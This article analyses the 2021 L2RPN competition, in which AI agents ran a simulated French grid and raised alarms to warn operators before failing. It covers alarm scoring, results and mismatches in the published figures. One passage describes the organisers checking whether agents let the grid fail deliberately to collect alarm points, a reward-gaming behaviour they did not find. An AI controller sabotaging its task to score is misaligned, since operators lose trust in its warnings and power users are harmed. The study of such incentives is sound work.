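# The 2021 "Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust" competition: scoring AI grid controllers on warning before they fail

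## What did the competition ask of an AI grid controller, and why did it add alarms?

"Learning to Run a Power Network with Trust" was a 2021 competition for computer programs that operate an electricity grid. RTE, the company that runs the French high-voltage grid, organised it with partners from research institutes and universities. Each team submitted a program, called an agent, which had to keep a simulated grid running for a week at a time while a simulated opponent disconnected power lines. The agent also had to warn a human operator when it was likely to fail. These warnings, called alarms, made up 30% of the score.

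The competition was part of Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series that RTE began in 2019. Earlier editions scored agents only on how well they ran the grid.

### What operators do about an overloaded line

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the substations that feed towns and factories. Power spreads over every available path, and more of it takes the paths with less resistance, as Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, a primer for newcomers to L2RPN. This means nobody can send power down a chosen line. The heat produced in a line is proportional to the square of the current, and a hot line expands and sags. If it sags too far, electricity can jump to the ground, so every line has a thermal limit. Operators can tolerate a short overload while they look for a remedy,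 but if it lasts, protective equipment disconnects the line.

That protects the line but shifts its power onto nearby lines. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 80 megawatts each. If one disconnects, the other two must carry 120 each, which is over their limit. If one of those then disconnects, the last line has to carry all 240. Engineers call this a cascade. To guard against it, operators try to run the grid so that it would stay within its limits after losing any single element.

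On 8 January 2021, less than six months before the competition opened, a cascading failure split continental Europe's grid in two. It began at the Ernestinovo substation in Croatia with a busbar coupler, a switch that joined two busbars, the junctions where lines meet inside a substation. According to *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the official inquiry by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, heavy flow through the coupler set off several alarms between noon and two o'clock. The Croatian dispatchers judged the situation stable because their forecasts showed no further overload. After 14:00 the flow rose above the forecast, and the dispatchers were still discussing remedies when the coupler tripped. Its load moved to transformers in the same substation, which also tripped, and then to a line in Serbia. Once that line tripped,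 the grid lost its stability and lines disconnected from the Romanian-Ukrainian border to the Dalmatian coast. By the timings in an earlier ENTSO-E bulletin, *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), 43 seconds passed between the first trip and the split. Few customers lost supply, in part because large consumers in France and Italy had agreed in advance to automatic disconnection.

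The panel's first recommendation was that the operators should have used switching to arrange the substation so that as little power as possible ran through the coupler. Switching is also the cheapest remedy on Kelly and colleagues' list. An operator can take a line out of service, bring it back, or split a substation in two, and the power then divides differently among the remaining paths. Redispatch costs more because the operator orders one power station to produce less and another to produce more than the electricity market had planned. Cutting off customers comes last on the list.

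Switching needs only the circuit breakers that a grid already has, some of which can operate tens of thousands of times, but *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) still describes it as significantly underused. One obstacle is the number of options. Kelly and colleagues point out that operators don't have time to simulate them all, so they rely on experience. L2RPN started from the hope that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error, would find useful switching moves that people overlook.

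### The simulated task

Trial and error on a real grid would cause blackouts, so RTE built an open-source simulator, Grid2Op, which has since joined LF Energy, a foundation for energy software. Every L2RPN edition from 2020 on has used it, and teams may write their agents by any method, learned or hand-coded.

The 2021 grid was about one third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network in power engineering. Grid2Op's *Available environments* lists 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and 37 points of demand, some of which represent connections to the rest of the larger network. The organisers had used the same grid in 2020, but for 2021 they doubled the share of renewable energy to 20%, which made production harder to predict. Teams could train their agents on the equivalent of 50 years of simulated operation, or 250 years with the large version of the data.

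For the final test, the organisers ran each agent on 24 one-week scenarios. Each week is divided into 2,016 five-minute steps because human operators work from snapshots at that interval, according to *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022), a talk by RTE's lead AI scientist, who also led the competition. At each step, the agent receives the complete state of the grid, including the flow on every line and the production and consumption at every substation. It then acts or does nothing, and Grid2Op computes the resulting flows.

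*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' paper on the competition, counts more than 70,000 possible switching actions. Most of them are at substations. In principle, *n* lines, generators and loads can be divided between a substation's two busbars in 2^(*n*−1) ways, so a substation with 17 connections would allow 65,536 arrangements. The agent can also change production through redispatch or curtailment, which means ordering a wind or solar plant to produce less than the weather allows. These changes involve 20 continuous quantities and cost money, while switching is cheap.

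The agent can rearrange only one substation per step, and it must then leave the same equipment alone for three steps. A line that stays overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnects automatically, which by Marot's count leaves the agent two steps to respond. After an attack or a fault, the agent has to wait hours before it can reconnect the line.

An agent can use Grid2Op to simulate an action's effect on the current state of the grid before committing to it, much as a human operator would run a study. The ten best agents on each track of the 2020 competition all did this. The simulation shows how an action would change the present flows, but it doesn't predict the next attack or remove the uncertainty about demand and wind in the hours ahead.

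A scenario ends early if any demand goes unmet, even at one substation. The organisers call this a blackout, or "game over" in the simulator, though the everyday word suggests a much larger loss of power. By this standard, the European grid separation of January 2021 would have ended a scenario, although the expert panel found no major loss of supply.

The opponent attacked about once a day on average, at random times, and disconnected one line at a time from a list of ten. Each attack lasted two to eight hours.

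### Why the organisers wanted a warning

By the end of 2020 the best agents were impressive but still failed often. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the main 2020 competition, which attracted more than 300 participants and already included an opponent on its "robustness" track. Of that track's 24 test weeks, there were nine that no agent finished, though seven of those nine looked winnable afterwards with the available actions.

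The worry is easier to understand from the organisers' close study of one December week than from the totals. The winning agent, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, survived an attack on a very high-voltage line at six in the morning. It made 20 moves in four hours, some in combinations of three to five, and the organisers thought some of these sequences could count as superhuman. It then failed under a later attack that they judged a human could most probably have handled. They may have overestimated the human a little, since they also listed this week as one of two that looked nearly impossible without tools the agents lacked, such as cutting off part of the demand. Even so, an operator watching the agent handle the morning attack would have had no sign that the next one would defeat it.

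In a draft of the competition paper, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) wrote that even the best agents failed in over 30% of test scenarios. They called these failures catastrophic because the agents gave no warning first. They argued that an operator would have to supervise such an assistant continuously and would soon reject it. Marot also said in the talk that nobody would deploy these agents to run a grid alone and that operators would not trust them.

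The organisers thought that near-perfect performance was probably out of reach, so they proposed having agents predict their own failures. Their paper describes trust in terms of how well an agent runs the grid and what share of its failures it predicts. An agent that occasionally failed could still earn trust if it did well enough on both, because the operator would know when to take over and could do other work the rest of the time.

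An agent can report its confidence in every action and leave the operator to monitor it, or it can alert the operator only when its confidence is low. The organisers chose the second approach, which they compared to an automated car calling on its driver to take over in an emergency. They worried that too many alarms would wear the operator out, but also that with too few, the operator would drift "out of the loop", as automation researchers put it, and then have to step in without knowing what had gone wrong or where.

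### Three parts of trust, and the rules that stood for them

The organisers based their account of trust on Charles Green's "trust equation" from *The Trusted Advisor*, a book for people who advise clients. In the equation, trust depends on credibility, reliability and intimacy. Marot and colleagues applied these three qualities to software, and in the talk Marot matched each to a competition rule.

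An agent is more credible when it is open about what it is doing and explains the actions it proposes. The competition required only a limited explanation. The agent had to raise an alarm at the right time and identify one or more of three zones of the grid, so that the operator would know when and where to expect trouble, but it did not have to give a reason.

The organisers define a reliable agent as one that acts consistently in similar situations and "knows" (their quotation marks) the limits of its capabilities. They measured reliability by how well the agent operated the grid and whether it raised alarms before it failed.

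The organisers used "intimacy" to mean the quality of the relationship between the operator and the program over time, which depends on the right amount of contact and few misunderstandings. They represented it with an attention budget, a limited stock of the operator's attention that each alarm reduced.

The alarm budget is least like trust in how it treats relevant and needless warnings. In the organisers' account, a relevant warning should strengthen the relationship between operator and controller, and a needless one should weaken it. But every alarm used the same amount of the budget, which refilled only with time. No person received the alarms either. The budget and the scoring rules stood in for the operator, and an alarm had no effect on the simulated grid.

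### Leagues, prizes and dates

The competition ran as part of ICAPS 2021, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, and attracted about 100 participants. It had two leagues, one for new entrants and one open to anyone. ICAPS (2021) advertised $4,500 for the winner among the new entrants, $7,500 for the winner of the open league and $1,000 for the best student. Teams submitted their agents through CodaLab, whose page for the open league, *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), lists the $13,000 total as the reward.

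The leagues shared a calendar until the final test, as a comparison with CodaLab's separate page for new entrants shows.

| Start of phase, 2021 | New entrant league | Anyone league |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 1 July | 1 July |
| Development | 27 July | 27 July |
| Test | 22 September | 13 October |
| Legacy | 24 September | 15 October |

During the warm-up phase, teams tried out their agents and reported bugs or unclear instructions. In the development phase, they received scores on validation scenarios, which the organisers had selected by the same rules as the test scenarios. In the test phase, the organisers ran each team's last successful submission once on private data. The legacy phase then kept the environment open to latecomers who wanted to compare their results with the winners'.

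The timetable on L2RPN's *Competitions* page is slightly different. It lists the test as starting on 22 September and the competition as ending on 24 September, which are the new entrant league's dates. It also lists 10 October as the date for announcing the winners, three days before the test began in the league open to anyone. The organisers announced the official results in mid-October.

The 2020 competition had two separate tracks, but in 2021 alarms counted towards every team's score in both leagues. ICAPS told participants that they would have to design agents that could communicate when they might fail, and the official scoring code in Grid2Op adds an alarm component to the previous year's operating score. A team could submit an agent that never raised an alarm, but the organisers still gave it an alarm score, which counted for 30% of the total.

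## How was an alarm paid for and scored?

In the 2021 competition, an alarm used up operator attention as soon as the agent raised it, but it earned points only if a blackout followed within an hour.

### The attention budget

Marot and colleagues represent the operator's attention as a single number that changes at every five-minute step. If the agent raises an alarm, the number falls by 1. Otherwise it rises at a rate of 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. The agent cannot raise an alarm while the number is below 1. A day has 288 steps, and 1.5 divided by 288 is 1/192, so if *α* is the budget, the rules are:

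- after a step with an alarm, *α* becomes *α* − 1;
- after a step without an alarm, *α* becomes *α* + 1/192, but never more than 3.

An agent therefore needs 192 steps, or 16 hours, without an alarm to regain enough budget for one. A full budget covers three alarms in a row. After that, the agent has to wait 16 hours to raise a fourth, or two days to have enough for three again. Waiting longer adds nothing because the budget is capped at 3.

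Suppose the opponent cuts a line before dawn, and an agent with a full budget raises alarms at 6:00, 6:30 and 7:00 a.m. The ten steps between those alarms restore only about 0.05 of the budget, so the agent cannot raise another until about 10:15 p.m. If a second attack causes a blackout at 4:00 p.m., the agent cannot warn of it, even if the overloads are obvious.

RTE's *generate_sample.py* (2021), a script that produces example runs on a smaller test grid, suggests that the starting budget was 2. The script uses that value with the same price, maximum and refill rate as the competition. If the competition also started at 2, an agent could raise at most 12 alarms in a week of 2,016 steps. It would raise two immediately and then one every 193 steps (192 for the refill and one for the alarm itself), which fits ten more into the remaining 2,014 steps. Starting from a full budget of 3 would allow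 13. Either way, the agent has fewer than two alarms a day, while the opponent attacks about once a day on average.

The agent can plan around these limits because Grid2Op's observations include the current budget and the time since the last alarm. If the agent tries to raise an alarm without enough budget, the simulator produces a `NotEnoughAttentionBudget` error, defined in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Exceptions.attentionBudgetExceptions*. The scenario continues without the alarm.

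An agent can also lose an alarm that it had enough budget for, at least in the current version of RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Environment.baseEnv*, which runs each step of the simulation. The agent submits its alarm and its grid action together. If the action breaks a rule, for example by rearranging two substations at once, the simulator replaces the whole submission with "do nothing" before it registers the alarm. It preserves the newer alerts, which name individual lines, but not the 2021 alarms.

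### When an alarm earned points

The organisers considered 35 minutes, or seven steps, the ideal time between an alarm and a blackout, so that the operator would have time to study the problem and make an informed decision. They accepted alarms up to 25 minutes earlier or later. They thought an alarm in the last ten minutes came too late for such a study, and one more than an hour ahead was not selective enough. They noted that later competitions might change the 35 minutes, and Grid2Op has settings for both the ideal time and the size of the window.

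An agent that got through the week received 100 points, whether or not it had raised any alarms. An agent that blacked out after a valid alarm received up to 100 points, depending on the alarm's timing and whether it named the right zone. Without a valid alarm, a blackout scored −200. When several alarms fell within the window, only the best one counted, so a second alarm could make up for a badly timed first one.

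An agent that named the wrong zone lost a third of its points. The organisers' paper defines the right zone as the area of the cascade. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, a public class that teams could use to train their agents, has a more exact rule. It finds the lines that overloads disconnected first in the final cascade and accepts any zone that contains one of them. The location of the attack doesn't matter in itself, so if the opponent cuts a line in one zone and the diverted power overloads a line in the next, the agent has to name the second zone.

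### The printed formula and the actual scores

The scoring formula in the organisers' paper does not produce the scores in the same paper's results. Let *d* be the number of steps by which an alarm misses the ideal moment, seven steps before the blackout. The printed formula is then equivalent to:

100 × *F* × (1 − *d*/5)

*F* is 1 for the right zone and 0.67 for a wrong one. When the zone is right, the score falls 20 points for every step away from the ideal.

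For each week that either of the two best agents failed, the paper lists the time and score of the agent's best alarm. One alarm came nine steps before the blackout, so *d* is 2 and the formula gives 60 points for the right zone or about 40 for a wrong one, but the listed score is 56. For an alarm four steps before the blackout, *d* is 3 and the formula gives 40 or about 27, but the listed score is 42.7. For an alarm three steps before, *d* is 4 and the formula gives 20 or about 13, but the listed score is 24. The last two scores are higher than the formula allows even for the right zone, so the choice of zone can't explain the mismatch.

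A quadratic formula does fit:

100 × *F* × (1 − (*d*/5)²)

Here *F* is still 1 for the right zone, but exactly 2/3 for a wrong one. The same three alarms, all scored as naming a wrong zone, now come out as listed:

- nine steps before: 100 × 2/3 × (1 − 4/25) = 56;
- four steps before: 100 × 2/3 × (1 − 9/25) = 42.7;
- three steps before: 100 × 2/3 × (1 − 16/25) = 24.

All nine valid alarms in the paper's results fit the quadratic formula. The printed formula fits only the two that came exactly seven steps ahead, where *d* is zero and the two formulas agree apart from rounding.

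| Steps before blackout | Printed formula, right zone | Printed formula, wrong zone | Quadratic formula, right zone | Quadratic formula, wrong zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 66.7 |
| 6 or 8 | 80 | 54 | 96 | 64 |
| 5 or 9 | 60 | 40 | 84 | 56 |
| 4 or 10 | 40 | 27 | 64 | 42.7 |
| 3 or 11 | 20 | 13 | 36 | 24 |

The quadratic formula penalizes small errors less than the printed formula does. An alarm ten minutes from the ideal time keeps 84% of its points, rather than 60%.

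Both formulas give zero at the edges of the window, two and 12 steps before the blackout. But in the paper's results, agents whose best alarm came two steps ahead received −200. The `AlarmReward` class also gives the minimum score when the timing earns zero, because it doesn't treat the alarm as valid. So in practice, an alarm had to come three to 11 steps (15 to 55 minutes) before the blackout to count.

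`AlarmReward` also uses a quadratic formula, but it can't have produced the published scores. It halves the score for a wrong zone, so the three alarms above would have earned 42, 32 and 18. Its minimum is −1, which becomes −100 on the competition's scale, half the actual penalty.

The official 2021 scorer in Grid2Op gets its alarm points from a separate class, `_AlarmScore`, and multiplies them by 100. This class may differ from `AlarmReward` by little more than a couple of constants. `AlarmReward` doubles the score for an alarm that names the right zone, then divides every score by two, so an alarm for the wrong zone gets half as much. With a factor of 1.5 instead of two, it would get two thirds as much, which matches the published results.

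The difference could have mattered to a team that trained its agent on `AlarmReward` with the default values. The agent would have learned to put too much weight on the zone and too little on failing without a warning, compared with the competition's scoring.

### The total score

Each total combined the two scores:

total = 0.3 × alarm score + 0.7 × operational score

The runner-up, for example, had an alarm score of 31.17 and an operational score of 54.69, which gives its total of 47.63.

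The operational score measures how cheaply the agent ran the grid. At each step, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.l2RPNSandBoxScore* adds up the energy lost in transmission, the production shifted by redispatch, the renewable energy curtailed and any use of storage, and prices the total at the cost of the most expensive generator then running. Switching adds no cost of its own, though it can change the losses. The official scorer puts the result on a common scale using reference runs of the same scenarios, including one in which the agent does nothing. Marot gives the final range as −100 to 100. Blackouts lower this score too, so an agent that fails without warning loses points in both parts.

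The 30% weight understates how much alarms could matter. The alarm score runs from −200 to 100, a range of 300 points, while the operational score has a range of 200. After weighting, alarms can change a week's total by up to 90 points and operation by up to 140, so alarms account for 39% of the combined range. Suppose a week ends in a blackout and the agent's operational score is −20. Its total is −74 without a valid alarm and 16 with a perfectly timed alarm for the right zone.

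The organisers gave survival the maximum alarm score of 100 because they thought avoiding failure should always be the better choice. But a perfect alarm before a blackout also earns 100, so in that case only the operational score favours survival.

### What the rules encouraged

By far the largest jump in the score is between alarms raised two and three steps before a blackout. An alarm two steps before leaves the agent with −200, while an alarm three steps before earns 24 points even if it names the wrong zone. That five-minute difference changes the week's total by about 67 points. Naming the right zone adds at most 33 points to the alarm score, or ten to the total. An agent therefore had much more to gain from raising any alarm within the window than from predicting where the trouble would start.

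The cutoff also disadvantages an agent that raises an alarm only after an overload appears, because only two steps then remain before the line disconnects. If losing that line causes an immediate blackout, the alarm may come just too late. To score reliably in such cases, the agent has to recognise the danger before the overload appears.

False alarms carried no direct penalty. An agent that survived the week received its 100 points even if it had used its whole budget on needless warnings. A false alarm mattered only if it left the agent without enough budget for a later alarm. The organisers say that trust falls substantially when an agent fails without warning at a time when the operator could have paid attention. The scoring rule did not make this distinction, and an agent that failed without warning received −200 whether or not it had enough budget left for an alarm.

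The budget stopped agents from scoring well by raising alarms at random. Each alarm is valid for a blackout at any of nine steps, so 12 alarms cover at most 108 of the 2,016 steps in a week, or about 5%. A full budget allows three alarms at once, which is too few to cover a long attack. Spaced nine steps apart, they cover 27 steps, or two and a quarter hours, and attacks can last eight hours.

Some false alarms have almost no downside, though. A full budget can't refill any further, so an agent that has one can raise an alarm on weak evidence and lose only the option of a third alarm in the next 16 hours. It has even less reason to save near the end of the week, because leftover budget is worthless and Grid2Op lets the agent observe both the current step and the final one. A human operator's attention still matters the next morning, so a controller tuned to this rule could learn a habit that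 makes no sense outside the competition.

Under `AlarmReward`, an alarm that names more than one zone gets no credit for location, even if one of the zones is right. This prevents an agent from earning that credit by naming all three zones every time. But it also means an agent choosing between two zones should name only one, because a guess might earn the extra points and a wrong guess scores no lower than naming both. An operator would probably rather know that both zones were at risk.

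`AlarmReward` also gives an agent the minimum score if overloads disconnected no line during the final step, even if the agent raised an alarm exactly 35 minutes before the blackout. The simulator clears its record of these disconnections at the start of each step, so a line that tripped earlier doesn't count. A scenario can end without such a disconnection when an agent has overused redispatch and the power stations can no longer increase production fast enough to meet demand. The restriction makes some sense for a competition about cascading failures, but an operator would want a warning of this failure too. The published results don't give the cause of each blackout, so they can't show whether `_AlarmScore` applied the same restriction in the final test.

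## How well did the entries warn before they failed?

The two best agents each blacked out in eight of the 24 test weeks. The winner, from team Xd_silly, raised a valid alarm before five of its blackouts, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, before four. In six of the other seven blackouts, the agent raised an alarm ten minutes ahead, but the scoring rules required at least 15.

Nearly all the published analysis comes from the organisers. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of L2RPN teams' methods, found no paper by any of the 2021 winners. The top four teams did publish their code, and RTE's *External Contributions* links to it.

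### The leaderboard

| Rank | Team | Total | Operational score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| 2 | SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| 5 | lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

Maze-rl came third and IndigoSix fourth, and both scored between SupremaciaChina and lujixiang in every column. Maze-rl won the 2022 competition, and lujixiang had come third on both tracks in 2020, so the lower places did not go to beginners.

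All three columns rank the five teams in the same order. Marot and colleagues take the results to confirm that the scoring gave teams enough reason to work on their alarms as well as on running the grid. The ranking alone is weak evidence for this, because the operational score by itself would have produced the same order.

The size of the gaps between scores is better evidence that the alarms affected who won, even though the better operator also had the better alarms. Xd_silly finished 9.8 points ahead of SupremaciaChina. After weighting, about 6.2 of those points came from the alarm score and 3.6 from the operational score, so the alarm score produced nearly two thirds of the lead with only a 30% weight. An agent that survives 16 weeks and fails without warning in the other eight gets an alarm score of zero. With that score and the same operational result, Xd_silly's total would have been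 41.9, below SupremaciaChina's.

### Eight blackouts each

The organisers used the same attack times and durations for every agent so that no team would face a harsher week than another, but the attacks did not always hit the same lines. The opponent chose at random from its list of ten lines, favouring heavily loaded ones, and could be up to four times as likely to attack one line as another.

Each agent survived 16 weeks and failed in eight, and seven of those eight weeks were the same for both. The table below covers the nine weeks in which at least one agent failed. Each week's label begins with the month, and a full week is 2,016 steps.

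| Week | Xd_silly: blackout at step | Best alarm, steps before | Alarm score | SupremaciaChina: blackout at step | Best alarm, steps before | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dec12_1 | 66 | 2 | −200 | 66 | 2 | −200 |
| dec12_2 | 710 | 9 | 56 | 709 | 8 | 64 |
| feb40_1 | 22 | 2 | −200 | 23 | 3 | 24 |
| jan28_1 | 1,997 | 4 | 42.7 | 790 | 15 | −200 |
| jan28_2 | 678 | 7 | 66.7 | 668 | 9 | 56 |
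| jun01_1 | 953 | 7 | 100 | survived | – | – |
| mar07_1 | survived | – | – | 1,700 | 2 | −200 |
| nov34_1 | 1,282 | 8 | 64 | 1,267 | 2 | −200 |
| nov34_2 | 163 | 2 | −200 | 1,656 | 4 | 42.7 |

The organisers calculate from these results that Xd_silly predicted 63% of its failures and SupremaciaChina 50%. But in the seven weeks in which both agents failed, each gave a valid alarm four times. The difference comes entirely from the two weeks in which only one of them failed. Xd_silly gave a perfect alarm before it failed in June, while SupremaciaChina failed in March and its alarm came too late.

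Two agents could also fail in the same week under very different circumstances. In nov34_2, Xd_silly lasted less than 14 hours, while SupremaciaChina lasted nearly six days. In jan28_1, Xd_silly came within 95 minutes of finishing the week, while SupremaciaChina failed on the third day.

### Late by five minutes

In the February week, the two agents' scores differed by 224 points because one survived a single step longer. Both raised their best alarm at step 20, less than two hours into the week, so an operator would have received the two warnings at the same moment. Xd_silly blacked out at step 22 and scored −200. SupremaciaChina lasted until step 23, so its alarm was valid and earned 24 points, though it received only reduced credit for location.

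Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina each had three blackouts that came exactly two steps after an alarm. Marot and colleagues explain that the agents raised these alarms too late and then could not survive long enough, often right after an attack on a high-voltage line. This timing is about what one would expect from an agent that reacts only once a line is overloaded.

The share of predicted failures therefore depends heavily on where the window ends. If an alarm ten minutes ahead had counted as valid, Xd_silly would have warned before all eight of its blackouts and SupremaciaChina before seven. Even if those alarms had earned no points and only avoided the penalty, each agent's alarm score would have risen by 25. The winner's figure of 63% excludes the alarms it raised before the other 37% of its blackouts, which came too late to count.

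In the remaining miss, in jan28_1, SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early, and then ran out of budget. This is the only one of the seven misses that a larger attention budget might have prevented. In the other six, the agent had enough budget for an alarm but raised it too late.

### When and where

The nine valid alarms came three to nine steps before the blackout. On timing alone, they would have earned an average of 80% of the available points under the formula that matches the published scores. The organisers at first interpreted the alarms in two weeks, dec12_2 and jan28_2, as good foresight. In those weeks, both agents failed towards the end of an attack, when they had had time to predict the failure, and their last alarms came seven to nine steps ahead.

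The organisers qualified this reading because both agents had run out of budget by that point and would probably have raised another alarm if they could. They thought the agents had "luckily" run out at the right time. More generally, they suspected that an alarm more than seven steps ahead was often just the last one the agent had budget for. Four of the nine valid alarms came eight or nine steps ahead.

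The timing of the alarms is poor evidence of foresight, because an agent that raises alarms throughout an attack until its budget is gone will sometimes stop at about the ideal moment by luck. That luck did not inflate the scores, since one more alarm could not have lowered them.

The entries were worse at identifying the zone. Only one of the nine valid alarms, Xd_silly's in June, earned full credit for its zone. The other eight had scores consistent with the two-thirds factor for a wrong zone. An agent picking one of the three zones at random would have been right at least a third of the time, or about three times in nine. With only nine alarms, it would still get at most one right about 14% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the agents were worse than chance, and it gives no sign that they were better.

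The agents may have located failures better than these scores suggest. If the official scoring treated alarms for several zones as RTE's public alarm class does, some of the eight may have included the right zone along with another. The organisers described the agents as "not accurate enough" about the location, which would fit either a wrong zone or too many zones.

Neither team lost many points on location. With full location credit for every valid alarm, Xd_silly's alarm score in these weeks would have been about 4.8 points higher and SupremaciaChina's about 3.9. After weighting, either gain would have added less than 1.5 points to the total. Raising a single late alarm one step earlier would have added 2.8 points to the total, even with the wrong zone.

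### How many alarms came to nothing

The organisers published several figures on how the two agents used the operator's attention. They gave no rate of false alarms.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget (maximum 3) | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Grid actions per week, average | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| Grid actions per week, maximum | 38 | 64 |

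The budget refilled fast enough for about 1.5 alarms a day, so both agents raised only around half the alarms they could have. They differed more in how they spread their alarms over time. SupremaciaChina spent the equivalent of 17 hours a week without enough budget for an alarm, compared with two and a half hours for Xd_silly. Marot and colleagues suggest that Xd_silly may have been better at estimating how reliable its own actions were. That is possible, but a stricter rule for raising alarms would produce the same figures even if its estimates were no better.

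The published figures allow a rough estimate of false alarms. Xd_silly ran the grid for 38,127 steps, or about 132 days, including both the weeks it survived and the time before each blackout. At 0.63 alarms a day, it raised about 83 alarms, of which five (about 6%) earned points before a blackout. By the same method, SupremaciaChina ran for 39,135 steps, or about 136 days, and raised about 106 alarms, of which four (about 4%) earned points before a blackout.

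These percentages are estimates, and they slightly understate how often the alarms were right. The scenario table lists only the best alarm before each blackout, so there may have been others in the same window. The percentages also leave out the late alarms and the one early alarm, which were followed by blackouts. Counting every alarm in the table as correct, whatever its timing, raises the shares to about 10% and 8%. Around nine in ten alarms still have no matching blackout in the table.

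The agents raised fewer alarms than they faced attacks, and some of the alarms that were not followed by a failure may still have been useful. After losing an important line, an agent could reasonably warn that it might fail and then manage to keep the grid running. An operator might be glad of that warning. The published figures do not separate these near misses from alarms raised when little was wrong. Telling them apart would require replaying the alarms and checking how close the grid was to failing each time.

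An operator would have received an alarm every 38 hours from Xd_silly, with a blackout inside the scoring window after roughly one in 17 alarms. SupremaciaChina would have raised an alarm every 31 hours, with a blackout inside the window after roughly one in 27. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much work each alarm creates, which the competition did not measure.

### Could the agents have done this by chance?

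Alarms at random times would have done much worse. Even an agent that used its whole alarm budget this way would catch only about 5% of blackouts, and its chance of catching four or more out of eight would be less than one in a thousand.

But this baseline is easy to beat, because an agent can see when the opponent has cut a line. Suppose that every blackout occurs during an attack and that attacks last four hours, as they all did in 2020. An agent that saved its alarms for attacks could raise about 1.5 during each, and even at random moments they would cover up to 28% of the attack. At 28%, it would catch at least four of eight blackouts by luck about 16% of the time, and at least five about 4% of the time. The two agents raised only about half as many alarms, which would reduce the coverage to 12% for Xd_silly and 15% for SupremaciaChina, so they probably beat this baseline too. But their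 lead over it is much smaller than their lead over the 5% baseline, and much of the difference between the two baselines comes from noticing that a line is missing.

The difference between the agents is well within chance. Each had eight blackouts. Xd_silly warned of five, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 24% to 91%, and SupremaciaChina warned of four, which gives 16% to 84%. In the long run, either agent might warn of anywhere from a quarter to four fifths of its blackouts. If the true rates were 63% and 50%, it would take about 240 blackouts from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one blackout every three weeks, each agent would have to be tested on about 730 weeks. The organisers had simulated more weeks than that for training, but a final test of that length would have taken 30 times as much computing.

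Operators need agents that fail less often as well as better warnings, and the intervals for survival rates are also wide. Surviving 16 of 24 weeks is compatible with a long-run survival rate of 45% to 84%.

### The table and the leaderboard do not match

The scenario table should reproduce the alarm scores on the leaderboard, since each survived week is worth 100 points and the table has the rest. It doesn't:

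- Xd_silly: (16 × 100 + 329.4 − 3 × 200) / 24 = 55.4, against 51.94 on the leaderboard;
- SupremaciaChina: (16 × 100 + 186.7 − 4 × 200) / 24 = 41.1, against 31.17.

The middle number in each sum is the agent's total for valid alarms. Changing that number can't close the gap for SupremaciaChina, because its 16 survivals and four penalties alone average 33.3, and a valid alarm can only add points.

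A different formula for the leaderboard probably doesn't explain the difference either. Under the quadratic formula that fits the scenario table, every possible score for a week is a multiple of 4/3, so an average over 24 weeks must be a multiple of 1/18. All three alarm scores in the leaderboard table are multiples of 1/18, rounded to two decimals: 935/18 is 51.94, 561/18 is 31.17 and −99/18 is −5.50. Fewer than one in five numbers with two decimals would match in this way, so all three are unlikely to match by chance. The leaderboard scores therefore appear to be equally weighted averages over 24 weeks, under the same formula as the scenario table. The official scoring code in Grid2Op also contains no further adjustment to the alarm score that would account for the difference.

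The two sets of results most likely come from different runs. The rules on CodaLab allowed each team a single final run, but the organisers may have run the best agents again for their analysis. The opponent could then have cut different lines, or the agents could have made different choices. Marot and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch, so this is a guess.

If each agent also had 16 survivals in the official run, only one count of valid alarms fits each leaderboard score. Xd_silly must have warned before five of its eight blackouts, as in the table, but SupremaciaChina before only three. If SupremaciaChina had 15 survivals, it must have warned before four of nine. The ranking is the same either way, but the published shares of 63% and 50% probably come from a different run than the one that decided the prizes, and another run of the same agent could easily change its share by one blackout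 in eight.

### The organisers' verdict

Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents "cannot yet be considered trustworthy enough". The agents did well on only one of the three qualities in the researchers' account of trust.

The organisers considered the agents reliable because they ran the grid well and could raise alarms before they failed. That is generous, given that the agents failed in a third of their test weeks. The organisers had complained about a similar failure rate after the 2020 competition, though the 2021 grid was harder to run. In 2021, however, fewer failures came without a valid warning. The scenario table shows three such failures in 24 weeks for Xd_silly and four for SupremaciaChina. Without alarms, each would have had eight.

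The organisers wrote that the agents mostly failed on credibility because they were not selective enough about the time of the alarm or the area of the failure. The zone scores support the criticism about area. The criticism about timing fits the large number of alarms without a blackout better than it fits the valid alarms, which were fairly well timed.

They also found intimacy limited, because the agents took too little account of the attention budget when they raised alarms. The figures support this more clearly for SupremaciaChina, which had too little budget left to raise an alarm for a tenth of the time, than for Xd_silly, which rarely ran short.

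The organisers also checked for a form of cheating that their rules might have encouraged, in which an agent that had already raised an alarm lets the grid fail on schedule to collect the points for it. They saw no sign of this in any of the failed weeks, which they called reassuring.

They attributed the shortcomings in credibility and intimacy to the agents' mostly hand-written rules for raising alarms, and suggested that an agent might have to learn when to warn.

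## How did the agents decide when to raise an alarm?

The two best agents mainly reacted to overloaded lines. Xd_silly first searched for a way to relieve the overload and raised an alarm only if it found none. SupremaciaChina followed a few fixed rules and also used a neural network to rate how appropriate an alarm would be. The third-placed agent, maze-rl, based its alarms on a search through possible futures.

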